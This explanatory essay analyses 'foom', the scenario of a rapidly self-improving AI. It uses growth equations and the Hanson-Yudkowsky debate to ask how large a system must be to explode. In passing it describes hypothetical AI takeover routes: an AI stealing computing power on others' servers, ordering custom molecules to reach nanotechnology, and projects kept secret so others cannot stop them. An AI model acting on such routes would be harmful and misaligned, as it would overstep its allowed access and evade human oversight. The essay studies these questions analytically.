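# Foom: How Large a Self-Improving System Must Be for a Sudden Intelligence Explosion

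## What foom means, and what it means for a system to live on its own innovations

Foom is an informal name for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that within hours, weeks or months it far surpasses everything around it. The scenario depends on a feedback loop in which researchers build an AI system that is good at AI research, the system helps to build a better one, and the cycle repeats. Much of the argument over foom concerns its speed, but another question is how large a system must be before its own discoveries could drive a sudden intelligence explosion. Size matters because a program, a company and a country each improve partly through their own discoveries and partly through other people's.

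The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

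This gives a direction but no rate. Each better design might be much harder to find than the last, in which case the improvements shrink and die out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took this to be the open problem. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates it with the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942. The pile's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron brings about. When k is below one, the reaction dies away. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky wanted to know the corresponding number for thought, which is how much more mental work a system gets back for the mental work it puts into improving itself. He sketched a "fizzle" for returns well below one, a "combustion" for returns slightly above one, and an explosion for returns far above one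 that arrive quickly.

The analogy illustrates why size could matter, though Yudkowsky warned against arguing from it and did not use it to discuss size. Each added layer of uranium bricks raised k, because a neutron then had more atoms to strike before it escaped from the pile. Fermi calculated that the reaction would sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers, so a smaller pile of the same bricks would not have sustained it. If self-improvement has a critical size too, a loop that runs away in a whole economy might die out in a single company. The analogy is loose, since a pile loses the neutrons that escape, while a company can go on using an idea that leaks out and is limited instead by lacking everyone else's ideas.

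### How fast, how local and how far

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the scenario on a blog with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI, where fast meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He used foom to mean a system far smarter than anything else around, which could quickly produce technological advances that would take humans decades. His example was full-scale molecular nanotechnology, which the AI might reach by ordering custom proteins over the internet from laboratories that deliver within 72 hours.

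That definition bundles together speed, locality and distance, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

Writers use "foom" for a range of speeds. Ten days after giving his definition, Yudkowsky wrote that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. He measured time in steps of a two-gigahertz processor, which takes about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week, 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, and he regarded that range as narrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used broader categories in his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014) summarised them in *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, as a fast takeoff of minutes to days, a moderate one of months or years and a slow one of decades or centuries. A later critic, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, took foom to mean a matter of days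 or hours. The core range is hours to months, with Yudkowsky's two years as an outer case. When the process starts is a separate question about AI timelines, which the textbook chapter *1.6 Takeoff* rightly distinguishes from takeoff speed.

Locality concerns who takes part in the takeoff. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, distinguished a local singularity, in which one entity or small group takes off in capability, from a global one, in which the whole economy does. He treated speed as a separate matter, and Hanson's position shows why. Yudkowsky remarked that most people who objected to his scenario objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Hanson had modelled a world in which computers do skilled human work, and in his model the global economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. That growth is fast, but the whole economy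 speeds up together, and a single project need not pull ahead of the others.

The word "singularity" can mislead about how far a foom goes, because in mathematics it suggests a quantity that goes to infinity. Sandberg listed infinite progress in finite time as one of nine meanings of the term, and found that few people, if any, considered it plausible. Yudkowsky's foom is finite. His AI improves until it nears the limits of its current hardware, and he guessed that it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude between the critical point and nanotechnology. Hanson preferred to measure total capacity to do things, something like economic output. On that scale, he reasoned, a system able to take over the world must be about ten orders of magnitude bigger than one human, since the world contains roughly ten billion people. The two men were partly measuring different things. A single mind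 may improve enormously in quality and still produce little compared with billions of people, unless the improvement also lets it multiply.

### Closed to ideas, open to goods

Hanson began his side of the debate with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of mutual improvement. It may sell some minor patents, but it keeps the main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own tool developers more productive. UberTool plans to continue this "closed self-improvement process", as Hanson called it, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson then asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why a self-improving AI project should be any more believable.

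A system like UberTool can be called innovation-closed, meaning that its improvement comes from ideas that arise inside it. This is a much weaker condition than self-sufficiency. UberTool could buy its steel, electricity and office space from other firms and still be innovation-closed. The AI in the explosion case that Yudkowsky described is also innovation-closed, because the new ideas are its own even though it uses other people's goods at every step. It rewrites its own software, buys or steals access to far more hardware on other people's servers, and later emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make molecules to order. It doesn't need to build a chip factory first.

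A laboratory that buys improved goods also imports the innovations behind them. When it replaces last year's chips with this year's, it benefits from whatever the chip designers and the makers of factory equipment worked out in the meantime. Suppose that the rest of the world stopped inventing tomorrow but went on producing and selling everything it knows how to make today. A fully innovation-closed laboratory would improve as fast as before, since it could still buy any amount of today's chips, while one that relies on next year's chips and other people's next papers would slow down. The share of its former pace that a laboratory kept would be a rough measure of how closed it was.

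The same test applies to inherited knowledge. Any AI project starts from an enormous stock of human discoveries, but closure depends on where its new ideas come from. An AI that reads everything ever published can still be closed, because those publications would still be there if the rest of the world stopped inventing.

### Degrees of closure and the crossover

Real systems fall somewhere between full closure and full dependence, and most are close to full dependence. Grace gave an example in which Google improves its search engine so that people find things 10% faster. Google's own staff use the search engine, so the improvement also speeds up Google's work. But if they spend only a couple of minutes a day searching, or about 0.5% of their working time, they save 0.05% of that time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. Google would need nearly 1,400 such improvements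 to double the speed of its work. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, arranged their meals and drove their cars, and all of these services became 10% better at once, the staff might become close to 10% more productive. Eight such rounds would more than double the pace.

Bostrom defines the crossover as the point beyond which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by work that others perform on it. In his picture of a takeoff, machine intelligence passes the human level, then the crossover, then the point where one system matches the whole of civilisation. Grace preferred to say that a project's inputs have become mostly its own outputs. Her wording is better for questions about size, because an AI that improves itself by studying and copying other laboratories' discoveries is acting for itself but still depends on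 ideas from outside. On her reading, the crossover is the halfway mark on the scale of closure.

Grace compared two projects in a simple model. Both start a tenth as large as the world and grow at the same initial rate, but one supplies all of its own inputs, while the other gets most of its improvements from the world. The self-supplied project takes off far sooner and more abruptly because its growth increases all of its input, while the other project's growth increases only a small part. The project with outside help doesn't reach crossover until it is as large as the world. This is expected if contributions are proportional to size, since a project a tenth as large as the world would contribute a tenth as much to its own improvement as the world does. So anyone who thinks a small project could pass the crossover needs a reason why its own work would improve it far more, unit for unit,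 than everyone else's.

Grace pointed out that even the fastest growth does not imply crossover, because a very large project might still mostly trade with the rest of society, using society's innovations and contributing its own. If a project makes one useful idea for every nine it picks up from outside, and both numbers double each year, then after five years it has 32 times as many new ideas to work with but still makes only a tenth of them. Grace noted that the outside world may well keep up in this way, because it includes other fast-growing AI projects and because AI may be speeding up research in every other industry too.

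### A ladder of sizes

The world economy is closed by definition because it has no outside source of ideas. People within it made every innovation it uses, so it is already past the crossover. Yet world output has grown roughly exponentially over recent decades, which is combustion in Yudkowsky's terms. A closed system therefore needs high returns on its ideas to produce an explosion.

Some people conclude that humanity is already in the middle of a foom because the world has long built on its own inventions. Yudkowsky objected strongly to this in the debate with Hanson. He argued that inventing agriculture and using the surplus to feed more inventors is different from directly rewriting the algorithms that do the thinking, even if the two turn out to behave alike. He has a point about the kind of feedback, but closure is about where the feedback loop runs, and we can ask that about either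 kind.

Between a single program and the world there are many possible places to draw the boundary. Five of them correspond to positions that people hold or to actors that exist:

| System | What lies inside it | Where outside ideas still come from |
|---|---|---|
| Program | An AI's own code, running on hardware that others supply | Its programmers and all other researchers |
| Small project | One team with its AI systems and computers | Published research, better software and better chips |
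| AI company | A large research staff, its AI models and its computing clusters | Rival companies, universities and chip designers |
| Country with its chip industry | AI companies, universities, chip designers, chip factories and power plants | Foreign research and foreign machinery |
| World | Everything | Nowhere |

Systems further down the table contain more of the sources of the ideas they use, so they are more closed. They also contain slower parts. A program can change its own code in moments, while a country may have to build a factory before it can make better chips.

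The size that a foom requires determines whether one actor could pull away from everyone else and how much warning the others would get. If a small project is large enough, a little-known group could come to outmatch everyone, and the rest of the world might only find out afterwards. If a foom requires the whole world economy, everybody's output accelerates, and the acceleration alone doesn't put any single actor ahead. When Yudkowsky allowed that a foom might last two years, Hanson replied that if the AI were visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". That is reasonable for a team in one building, but less so for an effort that needs a national chip industry, because many outsiders would see the industry's orders for machinery and electricity.

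## The growth equations, and what a system's size changes in them

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how fast an economy finds new ideas. Several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it, as Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One of its inputs is the amount of research done at once, which depends on a system's size, so we can use the equation to work out what a large system gains over a small one.

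### Jones's equation

The equation gives the rate of progress as a product of three factors:

dA/dt = δ · L<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. In models of AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, which is how much useful work the software gets out of a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

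The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers working at the same time make progress only twice as fast, because they repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β is positive and accounts for the fishing-out effect, in which later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would improve the technology by the same percentage every year. With β at 0.4, that percentage falls by about a quarter each time the technology doubles.

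AI researchers have already made some of the easiest discoveries in their field, and those discoveries can't be made again. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples. Researchers removed duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and they corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

With β above zero, a fixed workforce can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to a growing population, which better technology had made possible. In an intelligence explosion, extra AI would play the role of the extra people.

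### Letting AI do the research

Suppose AI systems do all of the research. The size of the workforce then depends on how much compute there is and how efficiently the software uses it. If a new algorithm halves the computing that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. So L = C · A, where C is compute, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

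Better software now affects the pace of research in two ways. It enlarges the workforce, which adds λ to the exponent on A, and it uses up easy ideas, which subtracts β. The combined exponent is p = 1+λ−β. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as the technology advances. If p is above 1, which happens when λ exceeds β, that rate keeps rising and A goes to infinity at a definite date.

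The substitution leaves out human researchers, so this version of the model applies only once AI has taken over all their work. It also measures efficiency rather than intelligence, so Ord suggests "labour explosion" as a more accurate name. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because a real AI could also work on making itself smarter.

We can also state the threshold using returns to research, the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In Jones's equation this is λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. The reason 1 is the dividing line is easiest to see without duplication. Going from one million days of research to two million takes twice as much work as going from half a million to one million. If returns are 1, the AI workforce has also doubled in the meantime, so the step takes as long as the one before. If returns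 are 2, the workforce has quadrupled and the step takes half as long. If returns are 0.5, the workforce is only 1.4 times as large and the step takes 1.4 times as long.

Papers use the letter r for two different quantities. Ord's r is the exponent, 1+λ−β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses r for returns to research, λ/β. Both cross 1 at the same point, so confusing them doesn't change the conclusion about whether growth explodes, but it does change the estimate of how strongly. When λ is 0.75 and β is 0.25, r is 1.5 by Ord's definition and 3 by Chan and colleagues' definition.

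### When the blow-up comes

To find the date at which A becomes infinite, we can add up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of dA takes dA divided by the rate of progress. If p is above 1, adding these times from the starting level A<sub>0</sub> up to infinity gives a finite total:

t* = A<sub>0</sub><sup>1−p</sup> / ((p−1) · δC<sup>λ</sup>)

If p is 1 or less, the total is infinite and the blow-up never happens. Aghion, Jones and Jones gave the same formula in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) for the simplest case, where δC<sup>λ</sup> equals 1.

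The technology's initial percentage growth rate is δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sub>0</sub><sup>p−1</sup>, so t* is 1 divided by the product of λ−β and that rate. If λ−β is 0.1 and the technology initially grows at 100% a year, the blow-up comes after 10 years. The first doubling takes about eight months. Each later doubling takes 93% as long as the one before it, so infinitely many fit into the 10 years.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that Chan and colleagues take the infinity to mark the point where their model breaks down. The formula may still describe a long stretch of growth before that point, much as an exponential curve describes a bacterial colony until the food runs low. But the formula gives a single date with no margin of error, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* points out that it can't be used to work out how early an observer could distinguish the acceleration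 from ordinary exponential growth.

An explosion in this mathematical sense also need not be a foom. In the ten-year example, the technology must improve about a billionfold before it doubles within a month. With the same starting growth but a λ−β of 0.5, it must improve only about fiftyfold. A system barely past the threshold could therefore run into physical limits long before its progress became sudden.

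The date depends on the shape of the equation. Ord shows that if progress were proportional to A · log(A), A would grow faster than any exponential but stay finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is never infinite. They call infinite output in finite time a Type II explosion.

### Size changes the date

In this model, a system's size does not affect whether a closed system explodes, because that depends on p, and p depends only on λ and β. Compute does appear in the formula for t*, so a larger system reaches the blow-up sooner.

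*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. It compares how much a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next gain. If the first effect is larger, small gains grow from one round of development to the next. More compute, money or staff scales up both effects equally, which speeds up progress without changing the ratio between them.

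The difference in dates can nevertheless be very large. The example below compares a closed world, in which AI does all the research and technology initially grows at a rate of 100% a year, with a closed project that starts from the same technology but has 1% of the world's compute. The values of λ and β are illustrative, not estimates.

| | λ = 0.5, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.75, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent p = 1+λ−β | 1.1 | 1.5 |
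| Returns to research, λ/β | 1.25 | 3 |
| Time to blow-up for the world | 10 years | 2 years |
| Starting growth of the project | 10% a year | about 3% a year |
| Time to blow-up for the project | 100 years | about 63 years |
| Better start the project needs to match the world's date | 10<sup>10</sup> times | 1,000 times |

In the first column, λ is 0.5, so a hundredth of the compute yields a tenth of the research output, and the same progress takes ten times as long. After five years, the world's technology is about a thousand times better than at the start, while the project's is 67% better.

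The last row shows how much better the project's initial software must be for its blow-up to come on the same date as the world's. The required advantage is so large because the formula raises the starting software level only to the power λ−β, while it raises compute to the power λ. When λ−β is 0.1, initial software ten times better makes the blow-up come only 1.26 times sooner, and software 10<sup>10</sup> times better is needed to make it come ten times sooner. A project with a hundredth of the compute needs initial software 100<sup>λ/(λ−β)</sup> times better. That exponent is always above 1, so software a hundred times better is never enough.

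A small project would do better to find a more productive way of doing research, which means a higher δ. It would need a δ ten times the world's in the first column and about 32 times in the second. These multiples are demanding, but far less extreme than 10<sup>10</sup>. So the natural way to argue for a small project within this model is to claim that it has found a kind of AI that gets far more out of each unit of research than its rivals' AI does, rather than a more advanced version of what they have.

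*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, finds the same effect of size in whole economies. It starts with countries that neither trade with nor copy one another. If all of them grow exponentially at the same rate, an economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. If their growth accelerates along the same hyperbolic curve, the ratio between them increases. In Forethought's formula, the time to blow-up is inversely proportional to starting output, so the larger economy would reach blow-up in an eighth of the time.

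This analysis assumes that λ and β are the same at every size. Anyone who thinks a large system can explode where a small one can't must therefore explain what else changes with size. The exponents could change, if a larger system has a wider range of ideas to find. Or the feedback itself could change, since a larger system may include ways of improving AI that a smaller one lacks.

### Several feedback loops at once

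Jones's equation with AI labour has feedback only through software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) built a model that allows any number of feedback loops. They describe each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the pace of algorithmic discovery by 0.3%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

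The links in their model are the following, with letters chosen here for brevity:

| Link | A 1% rise in this | raises this by the stated percentage |
|---|---|---|
| a | Algorithmic efficiency | Pace of algorithmic discovery, directly |
| b | Algorithmic efficiency | AI capability |
| c | AI capability | Pace of algorithmic discovery |
| y | AI capability | Economic output |
| t | Compute for training | AI capability |
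| d | Data | AI capability |
| e | Compute for experiments | Pace of algorithmic discovery |
| k | Compute for running AI researchers | Pace of algorithmic discovery |

For software alone, with human labour, compute and data fixed, there are two loops. Existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which speeds up the search. Acceleration sustains itself if

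a + b·c > 1

This is a more general form of the earlier threshold. In Jones's equation with AI labour, a is 1−β and the product b·c is λ, so the sum exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β. The general form can be applied without knowing the whole equation, using only how strongly each step currently responds, though the responses may change later. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts today's AI research below the threshold.

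Capable AI also earns money, which pays for compute and data. With these economic loops, and provided that a is below 1 and the compute and data loop can't sustain an acceleration alone, the condition becomes

b·c/(1−a) + y·(t+d) + b·y·(e+k)/(1−a) > 1

The first term is the software loop, which on its own gives the same condition as before in rearranged form. In the second term, AI raises output, the extra output pays for more training compute and data, and these make AI more capable. This loop works without new algorithms. In the third term, the extra output buys compute for experiments and for AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on compute and data rises in proportion to output.

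Several loops can together pass a threshold that none of them passes alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.5, b is 1 and c is 0.4. The software condition gives 0.9, so acceleration from software alone fizzles out. In the longer condition, the first term is 0.8. If y, t+d and e+k are each 0.3, the second term adds 0.09 and the third adds 0.18. The total is 1.07, so acceleration sustains itself.

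### The smallest boundary that can explode

Cunningham and colleagues use their condition to ask whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. The condition can also help answer how large a system must be to explode, although that is a further inference and not a result in their paper. We can draw a boundary around a program, a company or a country and count only the loops that run entirely inside it. The smallest system that can explode is then the smallest one whose internal loops together pass the threshold.

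On this reading, size has two effects. More compute of the same kind makes the explosion happen sooner, as before. A wider boundary may also include a feedback loop that a narrower one cuts, which can turn a fizzle into an explosion. With the illustrative numbers above, a program on a fixed set of chips would fizzle, while a company that included the same program and could spend its earnings on more chips would take off.

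Deciding which loops are inside a system takes some care. Cunningham and colleagues let output mean either a country's GDP or a single AI firm's revenue. Since closure concerns ideas and not goods, a firm that spends its revenue on more of today's chips has the whole loop inside it. A loop that relies on next year's better chips is inside only if the chip designers are too. Even the purchasing loop weakens if the firm buys enough chips to drive up their price.

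Ideas that pass between laboratories form loops too. Burtsev shows that a group of research organisations can be self-amplifying even when every member would fizzle alone. Suppose that, in a pair of identical laboratories, a gain at one leads in the next round to a gain 0.7 times as large in the same laboratory and 0.4 times as large in the other. If they share nothing, an initial gain of 1 shrinks to 0.7 and then to 0.49. If they share, the total across both grows to 1.1 and then to 1.21, so the smallest system that can explode is the pair.

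As long as every link helps, widening a system's boundary never removes a loop. So if a small project can explode, any company, country or world that contains it can too. The reverse does not hold. People who disagree about the necessary size are in effect disagreeing about the smallest system, from a single program to the whole world, whose loops pass the threshold.

### Fixed costs, bottlenecks and spillovers

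The equations set no minimum size for an explosion. In the example with λ at 0.5, a project with a hundred-millionth of the world's compute would still produce an explosion, though only after 100,000 years. But real research has fixed costs, which set a minimum size even where the exponents would allow an explosion at any size. A laboratory that can afford only a hundredth of a large training run can't learn a hundredth of what the full run would teach, and a hundredth of a chip factory can't make any chips. Fixed costs probably matter more for a system that must make its own hardware than for one that only writes software.

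Bottlenecks are a more serious omission, because they can change the exponents as progress continues. Aghion and colleagues argue that if every task in a process is essential, growth depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve. They note that computers had become about 10<sup>11</sup> times faster since the Second World War while power plants had become only modestly more efficient, and economic growth had not accelerated. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI training. If training requires two processes that cost the same, and AI cuts the cost of one almost to nothing, the total cost only halves. Unless AI also improves the other process, the result is a temporary "growth spurt".

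Chan and colleagues name several possible bottlenecks, including compute for experiments, research tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more. Ord emphasizes how long one round of improvement takes. Burtsev adds that a loop can amplify itself for a while and then die down as the research nears the limits of its current approach.

Bottlenecks are also the most likely reason for a system's size to affect the outcome as well as the date. A project that runs short of chips and can't get more is stuck, while a country with chip factories can make them. But including more in the system helps only if the scarce input can grow quickly enough. If the bottleneck is a long experiment, even a system that includes the whole world may have to wait for it.

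The comparison between the closed project and the closed world also leaves out spillovers. A real project with 1% of the world's compute wouldn't spend a century rediscovering everything alone, because it could read papers, hire people from rivals and buy better tools as they came out. Forethought makes a similar point about countries, which can copy technologies that the leader worked hard to discover. Spillovers help small systems keep up, but only by making them less closed. A project that shuts itself off so that rivals can't copy its ideas may have to do without theirs, and its progress would then be closer to the long times in the table.

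## The view that one small project is enough

Yudkowsky and Bostrom made the best-known case that a single project could start a foom and complete it using its own ideas. When Yudkowsky described a typical intelligence explosion in 2013, he pictured it starting at a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government, which differ greatly in size but are all small compared with the world economy. In 2008, he suspected that a midsize computer cluster with the right program could do high-grade thinking much faster than a human brain.

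### A mind that rewrites its own methods

Hanson's imaginary firm UberTool had a real counterpart in computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's team, which built tools to make its own tool-building more productive. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it never outgrew its competitors. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of "recursivity", which he defined in his reprinted debate with Hanson as the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work or changes its own structure. A mouse helps an engineer edit text but does not change the engineer's brain.

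An AI that understood its own code could improve how it learns, remembers and looks for ideas, then use those improvements to find the next one. Yudkowsky compared this to using the interest on a bond to buy more bonds. People have always reinvested their knowledge, but they have never been able to reinvest in larger brains, faster neurons or better neural circuitry. He concluded that an AI's growth should be much steeper than anything in human economic history.

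Self-rewriting can cause a foom only if the changes make the system better at finding further changes. An optimizing compiler, for example, translates source code into a program that runs quickly. If programmers run one over its own source code, they get a faster compiler, but the new one makes the same optimizations as the old one, so a second pass gains nothing.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improvement loop either to level off or to grow explosively. In a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, the blog that hosted the debate, he wrote that steady progress at a human pace would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". A commenter, Goetz, called this the most important and controversial claim in the argument, and thought it convincing only if the process had no negative feedback to counter growth. Yudkowsky asked him for a plausible example of such feedback and a reason why the AI wouldn't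 remove it.

The growth equations partly support Goetz. If the exponent p is 0.5 and the technology initially improves at 100% a year, it is 36 times better after ten years and 121 times better after twenty. The percentage growth rate falls throughout, but the result is neither a flatline nor a foom, and a wide range of exponents below 1 gives similar results. Real research advances in uneven steps, which could make both stalls and jumps more common than the smooth curve suggests. Even so, the middle ground between a flatline and a foom is much wider than Yudkowsky allowed.

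### What brains gained from modest changes

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and he attributed most of the difference in ability to better neural algorithms. If each improvement had been far harder than the last, each should have taken evolution far longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky admitted that this comparison is very oversimplified, though he reached roughly the same conclusion from a more careful one. Since natural selection made these gains without foresight, he expected a deliberate designer to do at least as well.

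Yudkowsky also drew on the brain's energy use. A human brain consumes about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation allowed the same thinking on 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, evolution would favor a smaller brain, leaving more energy for the rest of the body. Hominid brains grew instead, so he concluded that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. He conceded that this shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size.

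The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't clearly show how large a system must be, because humans also outnumber chimpanzees and can tell one another what they have learned. Perhaps language was a one-time gain that an AI can't repeat. Yudkowsky answered that humanity may have gotten only a small part of the benefit of sharing knowledge, since people can't copy a skill from one brain to another as AIs could. But he granted that going from no sharing to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot. If sharing explains most of human success, the comparison suggests that large populations matter more than single minds. It is good evidence that better minds don't require exponentially more hardware, but weaker evidence that one mind could outgrow a civilization.

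### Chips that somebody has already built

A self-improving AI would put its effort where the returns come fastest. In Yudkowsky's example, an investment returning 0.1% an hour is far better than one that multiplies a hundredfold in a year, because 0.1% compounded hourly grows by a factor of about 6,300 in a year. So the AI would improve its code first, rent or steal computing power next, and build chip factories last. The first two steps need no new inventions from outside.

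More hardware might even start the explosion. Yudkowsky imagined a group that gets promising results from an AI design and carelessly runs it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. The extra hardware would raise the return on every improvement, possibly enough to push the system past the threshold. He thought it was almost impossible to estimate how likely this is.

The amount of spare hardware depends on when programmers discover the right algorithm. If they discover it early, the computers of the day may barely be able to run it, and further progress requires better chips. If they discover it after chip prices have fallen for decades, they can immediately run many copies of it, or run it very fast. This surplus, called a hardware overhang, makes a sudden foom most plausible if software was the last obstacle.

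One of Yudkowsky's own examples shows a disadvantage of being small. He noted that a $1 million innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1% is a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, an algorithm that saves 1% of the computing bill is worth a hundred times more to a laboratory with a hundred times the bill. A small project therefore has to skip many improvements that a large one would pay for, unless its improvements are unusually cheap to find.

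### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the argument into a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. People outside the system supply nearly all this effort at first, but the system's own share grows with its ability, which eventually brings it to the crossover.

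If the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant and faster than exponentially when recalcitrance falls. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to returns to research of exactly 1. The formula is therefore a way of organizing the question, and the prediction depends on how recalcitrance changes.

Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low around the human level. A system might lack only one insight, and finding it would cause a leap in ability. An AI that learned to read well could quickly absorb much of what people have written. If more computing power were already available than the AI was using (a hardware overhang), it could expand at once. He concluded that a takeoff, if it happened, was more likely to take months or less than to take decades.

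The crucial stretch in his account runs from the human baseline, where the system matches an ordinary adult with ordinary tools and sources of information, to the civilization baseline, where it matches all of humanity combined. If we simply count people, the distance is a factor of about ten billion, or 33 doublings. A project with enough chips to run a million copies of the system would complete 20 of those doublings on the day its software reached the human baseline.

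That is a generous way to count, since a million copies duplicate much of one another's work. It also assumes a project with enough chips to run a million copies, which is hardly small unless the software needs very little computing power. Bostrom thought AI might require a very large research program or only a small group, and he didn't rule out a lone programmer.

### How capable the first system must be

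Good's intelligence explosion begins with an ultraintelligent machine, which Yudkowsky considered sufficient but far more than necessary. Natural selection can't do computer science research, yet it produced human intelligence by searching through a naively estimated 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup> organisms. Human researchers are much cleverer than natural selection but have tried far fewer designs, and their decades of work on AI had not set off a foom.

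A large unexplored region lies between these two. An AI might be less clever than a computer scientist but try many more ideas, and search far more efficiently than evolution. It could also use each improvement immediately in its next search, whereas evolution could not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to design *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky thought that each new system that combines cleverness and search in a new way has some chance of starting an explosion. He put the chance for the next one at much less than 50%, because no earlier system had started one.

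He thought an optimizing compiler was too weak a starting point. As a practical upper bound, he proposed an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann that thought faster and along more parallel lines than any previous AI designer. He reasoned that if such an AI couldn't build something better than itself, humans couldn't either. His median guess fell between these two.

These bounds concern ability, so they don't determine how many people or chips a project needs. Yudkowsky acknowledged that partly intelligent search might not reach human-level intelligence without an unaffordable amount of computing. In that case, human researchers would have to keep improving the AI until it could do competent computer science itself. The project would then depend on human research almost until takeoff, and much of that research would probably come from other laboratories.

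### Why one project might win

If knowledge compounds, the most advanced country should pull further and further ahead. Yudkowsky argued that this doesn't happen because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year when Australia was growing at 3%, because China could easily import what others had already learned. Chimpanzees, by contrast, received none of the hominids' genetic improvements, so they kept falling behind.

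He described two extreme cases. In the most local one, only a few projects compete, they keep their research secret, and their AI designs are so different that improvements to one are useless to another. One project then passes the threshold because it has an algorithm that nobody else has. In the most global case, many similar AIs trade improvements, and an AI earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it. Each AI then gets most of its improvements from the others.

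Yudkowsky leaned toward the local case, mainly because he expected very high returns. He argued that if a trick turned its discoverer into a superintelligence within five seconds, the runner-up would be very unlikely to find it in the same five seconds, however much information leaked between projects. He also said that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing algorithms, which had moved him toward thinking the global case "not completely unthinkable".

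His argument for a winner also works for longer takeoffs. Suppose two projects follow the same accelerating curve, with p equal to 1.5, and one is seven days behind. A day before the leader's predicted blow-up, its technology is 64 times as good as its rival's. An hour before, it is nearly 29,000 times as good. Physical limits would eventually stop this growth, but a small lead could become decisive before then. If both projects were growing exponentially and doubling every month, a seven-day lead would always make the leader's technology only about 18% better.

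Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the gap between competitors. In past races for important technologies, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably end before a second project began its own, while one lasting decades would include many projects. With a takeoff of several months, either outcome is possible. He also expected an AI to turn a lead into dominance more easily than a government could, since its parts might share goals and keep secrets better than human officials.

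The steps in this case make different demands on a project:

| Step in the argument | Must the project live on its own ideas? | Must it have a lead? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rewrites its own methods | Yes, if the loop is to continue without outside discoveries | No |
| Modest design changes bring large gains | No, the changes can come from anywhere | No |
| Existing chips are enough | Only in that it can't wait for others to invent better ones | No, though rivals may compete for the same chips |
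| The system passes a threshold | Yes, if it is to pass alone | No |
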